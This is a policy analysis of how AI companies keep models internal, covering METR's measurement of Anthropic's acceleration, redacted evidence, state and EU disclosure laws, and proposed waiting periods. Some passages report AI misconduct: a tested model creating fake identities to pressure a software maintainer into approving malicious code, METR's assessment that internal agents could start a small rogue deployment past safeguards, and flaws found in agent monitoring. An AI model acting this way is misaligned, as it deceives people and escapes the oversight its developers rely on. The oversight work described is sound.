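Outsiders can't try a model that a company keeps internal, so they depend on what the company, its evaluators and its employees tell them, and they often learn about the model late. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff already had GPT-4, a much stronger model that the company didn't release until the following March.

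### Measuring the gap

In November 2026, METR published a chart of Anthropic's public and internal models that let outsiders estimate the gap between them. It showed each internal model's capability score and the date when most employees could use it. An early version of Mythos Preview reached most staff in late February, about three and a half months before the public could buy Fable 5.

Brinton used the chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public capabilities day by day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It was 5.4 points after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was switched off, and 4.5 in another variant of the calculation.

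The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score, even when different models have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected result = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

The constant a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all capabilities and difficulties together from a large table of results, then rescales them. Anthropic includes its own private benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores or compare them directly with Epoch's.

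The formula also explains why the index becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. Raising a result from 50% to 51% takes an increase of 0.04 in a × (C − D), but raising it from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. A one-point error in a test result near the top therefore changes the estimated capability about 18 times as much as the same error near 50%.

Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. dprkay (2026) put Anthropic's recent progress at about 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. METR estimated that this was 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would make the earlier rate about 15.3 points a year.

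| Average gap | At 29 points a year | At 15.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 1.9 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 points | 2.1 months | 3.9 months |
| 5.4 points | 2.2 months | 4.2 months |

The faster trend is the better guide here because it covers the period Brinton measured. On that trend, the public was about two months behind Anthropic's staff on average. That average is shorter than the wait for Fable 5 because the gap narrowed with each release and widened again with each new internal model. A follower seven months behind the public models would have been about nine months behind the internal ones.

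The company was probably more than two months ahead in practice. Some researchers presumably used each model before most employees could. Peter Wildeford also pointed out that AI companies run their models with far more computing power than customers do, so they can get more out of the same model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

A lead on benchmarks may also overstate a model's advantage in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The measure was the length of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a person would need. Estimates derived from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a five-point lead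 is a poor guide to how much more useful work an internal model can do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its findings rest on Anthropic's records of the models' performance.

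Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
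| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from choices the interval leaves out, such as which models to include and how to treat test difficulty. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

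METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else for about 0.2. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

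*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal polls in which employees said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run, and many experiments fail. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change.

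The scores of Anthropic's later internal models make it very hard to argue that the company's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could make that argument. dprkay found that the data also fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and suspects that the pace reached double only recently. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that progress accelerated, but not about how much.

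### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR disclosed in the assessment that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

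Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

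Companies have usually cited misuse when restricting a model. Here Anthropic openly cited competition, though it was concerned that rivals would learn its methods, not that they would distill its models. The concern is reasonable because a rival that knows which algorithms worked can skip many failed experiments, and one that knows the bottlenecks can spend its money on removing them.

A government would need much of the same information to judge whether AI progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public can't examine the analysis behind that finding. METR itself said that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

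METR also disclosed several reasons to be cautious about that judgment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could later lose access to AI companies if it criticized redactions.

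Even with these limits, METR's account is better evidence than a company's description of itself, because METR saw the missing material and was free to disagree. But it can't replace publication, because if another evaluator reached a different conclusion from the same records, outsiders couldn't tell which was right.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's work also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told evaluators. On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July; METR received a private version. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

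| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from AI | Significant, but less than 2 times | Central estimate just below 2 times |
| Direction of any error | – | More likely too high than too low |
| Chance that it exceeds 2 | – | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

Brinsa reported that, by METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private report pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

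Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out the uncertainty where it mattered most, and telling readers that the true figure might exceed two would hardly have helped a competitor. The August figure also isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.9, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the pace of progress in two periods.

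The public learned about the private wording on 5 November, 113 days after the end of the period it described. That delay was longer than the average delay in releasing the models themselves, which was about two months. At 29 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about nine AECI points in those 113 days.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's 186-page August report disclosed much that the company did not have to reveal, some of it alarming. One example was the unreleased Model 2.

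An earlier report shows how public use of a model can make up for weak disclosure. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the employee survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because it had evaluated Opus 4.6 and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. If nobody outside Anthropic had used the model, the absence of public reports would not have been evidence of low risk.

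### Published results, filings and leaks

Outsiders can check some of an unreleased model's outputs without access to the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so this was roughly 9%. About 45% of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer could check.

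The proofs were strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability. A mathematician can verify a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, and readers who know the number of attempts won't mistake the successes for typical results. But proofs don't show whether the model deceives its users or helps with hacking, or how much it cost to run.

Companies also publish system cards, usually when they release a model, describing its tests and safeguards. These cards sometimes contain information about the company's wider research. Mowshowitz found an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, about 1.7 times, in the system card for one of its small Haiku models. An internal model with no planned release may never get a card.

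Statistics about employees' work are a less direct source. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line of code was as good as before, this implied that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Outsiders can't determine the actual gain because they can't inspect the code.

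In its stock-market filing, Anthropic disclosed its spending commitments and its plan to have models help build their successors. Such statements are more reliable than a blog post because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But a filing covers what matters to shareholders, so it may omit a dangerous failure in an internal test.

Leaks can reveal some of what filings leave out. The employees who spoke to Axios in November described problems with control that no filing had mentioned. Reporters can withhold the name of a source who would otherwise lose a job, but readers then can't judge the source's position or see the test results.

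### METR's tests at four companies

Before its work at Anthropic, METR tested internal models in a broader pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, including full reasoning traces, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March.

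METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence under three headings:

- Means: what harmful actions the agents could carry out
- Motive: whether they might attempt them
- Opportunity: whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust in the following months.

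The companies could not veto the final report. METR didn't tie the assessment to a product launch, so METR could review a model before anyone had decided whether to sell it. METR had argued for this approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing before sale works well for toys and cars, whose main danger is to the customer, but a company's own use of an AI model can be dangerous too.

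However, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend or that mattered little to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to participate, but they make the result more useful for understanding the industry than for judging any one company.

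### Testing by governments

Governments can examine information that companies won't publish. In 2024 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, both then under earlier names, jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the findings.

Such tests can reveal behavior that a company's own tests miss. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reported that when the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Vetted customers had access to Mythos 5 at the time, so it was restricted rather than entirely internal.

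If the institutes receive models only shortly before launch, they may never see an internal model that a company doesn't plan to sell. The voluntary American scheme for early access also concerned upcoming releases. Companies can offer access to other models, but a government that depends on such offers won't know which models it hasn't been shown. Institutes also keep some results confidential, since a detailed account of a hacking test could help attackers, so the public may learn little even when its government knows a lot.

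### Outside evaluators as a substitute for publication

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information instead and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

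OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. In an earlier three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents, which suggests what outsiders can find with good access. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

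In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators' reviews can replace public evidence at this stage. Accountants can audit a company because they have agreed standards and clear claims to check. AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and a model's good results may show only that its training taught it to do well on the tests. Researchers need to see one another's evidence to develop better methods, and they can't learn much from the verdict of a confidential review.

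This is a strong objection to relying on verdicts alone, though answering it doesn't require a company to publish its training methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British AI governance institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. On a quarterly schedule, the private wording of Anthropic's August report would probably have come out a little sooner. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and report publicly on whether those claims hold. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies don't act on the findings.

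### Whether society can prepare without access

Patel argues that his rule, which requires companies to release a model publicly before using it to build its successor, would also make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do. People tend to judge AI by the models they can use. If those models fall far behind the best ones, voters and officials will plan for weaker AI than the companies already have.

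The reaction to METR's assessment supports part of this argument. Leaders at the AI companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating, yet Mowshowitz observed that the finding surprised many specialists, including METR's own team. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The companies' statements had evidently not convinced these specialists, perhaps because the companies gain from sounding impressive.

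But the same episode is evidence against requiring public access. Many people changed their forecasts after reading METR's redacted account, though they had never used the models it described. Disclosure can prepare people if it comes from someone independent and includes enough detail to be credible.

Disclosure is less useful to someone preparing for a particular effect. A tax office can't use an AECI score to work out which of its jobs a model could do, and a hospital can't use one to find out whether its software is vulnerable. Office workers and their employers learn most by trying the model themselves. For defense against hacking, giving defenders early access, as with Mythos Preview, is safer than a public release and more useful than an announcement, which would only alert them to the risk.

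A gap of two months also matters little to a legislature that takes two years to pass a law. Most of its unpreparedness would remain even if developers released every model the day they finished it. The gap would matter much more if progress sped up again. At 29 AECI points a year, a three-month hold withholds about 7 points of progress from the public. If the pace doubled, the same hold would withhold about 14.5 points, or more than 11 months of progress at the rate before October 2025.

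Some people worry that publicity speeds up the race. Competitors learn from news of a breakthrough that a goal is reachable, and the news helps them raise money to pursue it. Brinton instead believes that the lag between internal and public models intensifies the race unnecessarily. That is plausible, since a competitor that can't see how far ahead a company is may assume the worst and cut corners. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

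The worry that publicity helps rivals is a much better reason to hide methods than to hide a model's existence, test scores or failures. AI companies already advertise their breakthroughs to customers and investors. After OpenAI has announced that an unreleased model solved hundreds of mathematical problems, one more capability score would add little to its rivals' motivation.

A company can also show a government what it hides from competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Officials could then examine the evidence on bottlenecks without publishing it. Each additional reader would make a leak more likely, so the most sensitive training details might have to be limited to a few cleared specialists. Even so, the risk to Anthropic's lead would be far smaller than if the company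 published them.

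## Rules and proposals for models that stay internal

Laws in California, New York and the European Union already cover some AI models that a company never sells. They rely mostly on confidential reports, which give regulators some information about a model without revealing it to competitors. In September 2026 the White House added a voluntary accord on internal controls, and by December several people had proposed stricter rules. Two of these proposals would require a company to release its best model before using it for research, which would largely defeat the purpose of keeping it from rivals.

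### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to SB 53's.

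Both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps in-house, though other duties still apply.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Making a new model available to a third party | Before release | The public |
| Safety framework that covers internal use | Being a large frontier developer | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | The public |
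| Review of risk assessments | A decision to release a model "or use it extensively internally" | As part of that decision | The company |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Being a large frontier developer | Every quarter | State officials, in confidence |
| Incident report, noting any link to internal use | A critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | State officials |

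If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

New York and California each have one useful provision that the other lacks. New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services before developing or operating a frontier model there, and to renew every two years, so officials at least know which companies to watch. California protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report a concern, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

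Officials in both states can share the reports with other parts of government, so more people may read them. Even a leak would give a rival little help, though, because a summary of a risk assessment contains no model outputs and probably little about training methods.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying the system "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this covers internal deployment within the EU. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, but in their view a model that a company uses to speed up its commercial AI development shouldn't qualify.

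The Act's provision on general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, mentions only placing them on the market. But under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent needs tools and connections to the company's computers, so most internal models would count as placed on the market.

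The accompanying Code of Practice (July 2025) sets out how companies that sign it can comply. They must assess the most serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They also write a detailed Model Report. It describes how the company uses the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", in a passage quoted by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

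A Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, European regulators mainly get the company's general safety framework. This fits poorly with their reading of the recital, since an internal model that counts as placed on the market should also need a Model Report. The question is untested, and companies have a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

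Geography may matter more. If an American company's staff use a model only in California, the company has arguably not put it into service in the EU. New York's law is similarly limited to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

### What these laws miss

Neither American state defines "extensively". The term presumably covers a model that writes most of a company's code and excludes one that twenty researchers try for a week, but the statutes don't say whether to count users, hours or the company's reliance on the results. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, but regulators would struggle to check those from outside. A threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run the model would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless models and miss dangerous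 ones.

Internal models also change faster than companies report on them. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria. At Anthropic's recent pace, its best model improves between quarterly summaries by more than the average gap between its internal and public models. A company can also introduce and replace a model within a quarter, as has happened with versions of Fable.

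The regulators can't easily check what they receive, because both states require summaries rather than the underlying test results. The wording of a summary can greatly affect what regulators learn from it. Anthropic, for example, described the same speedup in different terms in the two versions of its August risk report.

A federal bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025 would give the government more access by letting the Department of Energy request code, training data and even weights. But officials could request these only from companies they know are covered, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. For a company worried about rivals, the bill is also the riskiest of these measures, because handing over the weights would create another copy that could be stolen.

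### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company never intends to sell.

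The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to several. The deadlines appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
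| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access is a fairly good description of both Anthropic's own incidents and the attack on Hugging Face.

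The commitments are weak, however. Stan points out that they are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet examined anything. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the company's directors, and nothing in the reported terms entitles the public or a regulator to see the findings, so a company can fully comply with the accord and still keep its best model secret.

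### Lists of what to disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what a company should report about its internal models. They count a model as internal if it helps with AI research, generates training data, tests other models or maintains important infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. This definition is clearer than "extensively", and it prevents a company from avoiding the duty to report a model by also selling it.

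The questions on their list cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Answering them doesn't require disclosing the model's outputs, so a distiller would gain no training data, though a rival could still learn something about strategy.

| Question to the company | What a rival might learn | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the internal model a variant of a public one? | That a new training run exists, long before any release | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay |
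| What share of the computing for running models goes to internal ones? | How the company divides its resources | Publish a rough or normalized figure, and give details in confidence |
| Which tasks does it do, and for how long without human direction? | New uses and internal workflows | Publish a general summary, and give details to trusted outsiders |

Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing the computing figure could also lead competitors to automate their own research faster, if it showed a large shift toward internal use. Other answers would mainly embarrass the company. If it disclosed that experts reviewed only a tenth of the changes to its training software, a rival would learn little, but regulators and customers would have reason to worry. Charnock and colleagues admit that summaries can't remove this kind of risk, but argue that finding such problems early is in the company's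 interest.

Under one proposal, companies would report benchmark scores at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The added work should be modest because companies already run many of the same tests for releases. But outsiders can't repeat these tests without access to the model, and they can't judge a safeguard from its description. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that a list of safeguards would not have revealed.

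Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors more public disclosure about the automation of AI research, partly so that scientists outside the companies can do better work on alignment and security. Trends and test scores seem safe enough to publish for that purpose, but Charnock and colleagues would send the details of a training process to regulators or trusted third parties instead.

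### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei begins his argument for embedded evaluators with the weakness of company self-reporting. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in September (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law that would require every frontier company to admit them. The law would also require a risk assessment each time a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally. That trigger is clearer than "extensively", although someone would still have to define when internal use begins. The law would let the government block internal training and use, as well as sales, through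 a defined legal process.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy, supports these parts of the plan. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland would still rather give the government the power to block models than leave companies to weigh the risks alone.

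Evaluation takes little staff time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year of METR's staff time, plus whatever time Anthropic's employees spent answering questions. Evaluators with access close to an employee's can look for dangers that no control covers, while the auditors in the White House accord assess whether a company's controls work.

Evaluators are the main risk for a company trying to protect its lead. They may see training methods and research plans, which could help a rival more than any collection of model outputs. The same organization may also work for several competitors, and METR has already studied four. Strict confidentiality rules can reduce this risk, and so can redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's report.

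### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He called the idea "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. It can still test the model or use it for other work, and the commitment does not require it to sell the model.

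Research doesn't stop during the wait, because staff continue with the previous model. If the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days costs them

lost time = W × (1 − 1/s)

A 60-day wait delays research by about 14 days if the new model would make it 1.3 times as fast, 30 days if it would double the speed, and 45 days if it would quadruple it. The rule therefore slows a company most after a big jump in capability, when the extra time is most useful for safety work.

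Forecasters have used more detailed simulations to estimate the total effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
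|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges and are based on a wait that applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. A company could avoid Amodei's wait by improving its models in small steps. Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in rules that rely on a company's own judgment of what is material.

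In another delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work. These staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Both assessments could be right, because Anthropic's next product slips by six weeks while the rest of its research continues.

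### Criticism of the 14 days

Anthropic can be criticized for adopting less than a quarter of the minimum it recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes this to pressure from investors and competitors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that nobody can stop. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the six waits would add up to 84 days. If research continues on the older model and each generation speeds up research by a factor of 1.3, the total delay is only about 19 days. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do.

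Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this gives Anthropic a reason to stay in the lead, which pushes everyone to go faster, and that the company's standards are still "woefully inadequate". A 14-day wait is at least easy to copy. If OpenAI adopts one too, that will be better evidence for Amodei's theory than anything Anthropic does alone.

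Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal rules should leave the states mostly free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause. He also thinks liability isn't enough on its own. That seems especially true for internal models, because an injured party has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face didn't know at first.

Lifland disagrees more deeply about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Gould and Bostock's 126 days would use up more than half of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

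The AI Futures Project also prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research over rules that block dangerous models until safety improves. Such a cap might make companies more willing to sell their best models, since chips they couldn't use for research could still serve customers.

### Rules that require a release

A waiting period gives a company a new reason to withhold its model. If Anthropic sells a model on the first day of a 90-day wait, a foreign lab that buys access can use it for research immediately, while Anthropic's own researchers have to wait. Patel anticipates this problem in his 90-day release rule, which he proposed as an amendment to Amodei's. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research during the wait.

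Brinton's rule also requires a release before research use but sets no wait afterward.

The earlier formula for a follower's lag shows how each rule affects a company that wants to keep a model to itself. A follower matches the model L + dH months after the leader finishes it. If the leader may start using the model for research after U months, its head start is

exclusive research use = L + dH − U

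Under Amodei's rule, U equals the waiting period, whether or not the company sells the model. Under Brinton's rule, U equals the hold, H, and under Patel's it is about H + 3. The table assumes a follower that is seven months behind and half dependent on public models.

| Rule | Exclusive use with immediate release | Exclusive use with a six-month hold |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 months | 10 months |
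| 14-day wait | 6.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 90-day wait | 4 months | 7 months |
| Release required (Brinton) | 7 months | 4 months |
| 90 days of public release required (Patel) | 4 months | 1 month |

Holding the model for six months adds three months to the company's head start if there is no release requirement, but subtracts three months if there is one. Under the requirement, each extra month of withholding delays the follower by only d months but delays the company's own research use by a full month. Neither Patel nor Brinton would forbid a company to withhold a model, but if d is less than 1, withholding would no longer help the company stay ahead in research.

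A release also gives distillers time to work. Alibaba's alleged campaign took about six weeks, so 90 days would be long enough for two like it. Patel's filter would keep rivals from asking the public model for help with AI research, but not from collecting its answers to ordinary programming questions.

The law would need a careful definition of "public". Otherwise, a company could charge a price that almost nobody would pay, limit each customer to a few questions a day, or weaken the public version until it barely resembled the internal one. Outsiders could easily confirm the release date and test the product, but they could not confirm that it was the same model the researchers use, or that research use had started only after the permitted date. Even a rule about public release would therefore depend on evaluators inside the company who could inspect its records.

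Both rules also cover only AI research. A company that kept a very capable model internal could still use it for hacking, persuasion or financial trading. The rules would slow the building of a more powerful successor, but they wouldn't prevent a small group from keeping exclusive use of the model it already had.

### Which measures can coexist with withholding

| Measure | What a rival gains | Main cost to the company | Who can verify compliance |
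|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Nothing, unless they leak | Staff time | Nobody, if the regulator sees only summaries |
| Auditor and board committee | Nothing, unless they leak | Audit fees and repairs | The auditor |
| Public disclosure list | Some knowledge of strategy and progress | Testing and possible embarrassment | Evaluators; outsiders only in part |
| Embedded evaluators | Only what their public report contains, unless they leak | Staff time and the risk of a leak | The evaluators |
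| Waiting period | Nothing | Slower research | Anyone with access to usage records |
| Release before research use | The model's outputs | Loss of exclusivity, or slower research | The public for the release; evaluators for the research use |

Only the last measure conflicts directly with denying rivals access. The others can be used together on a model that no customer ever uses. Evaluators could check the usage records to see whether a company had kept to its waiting period. They could also compare the quarterly summaries with the underlying tests, which state officials can't do now. The regulator would get the evaluators' full findings, and the public would get their conclusions and perhaps a capability score.

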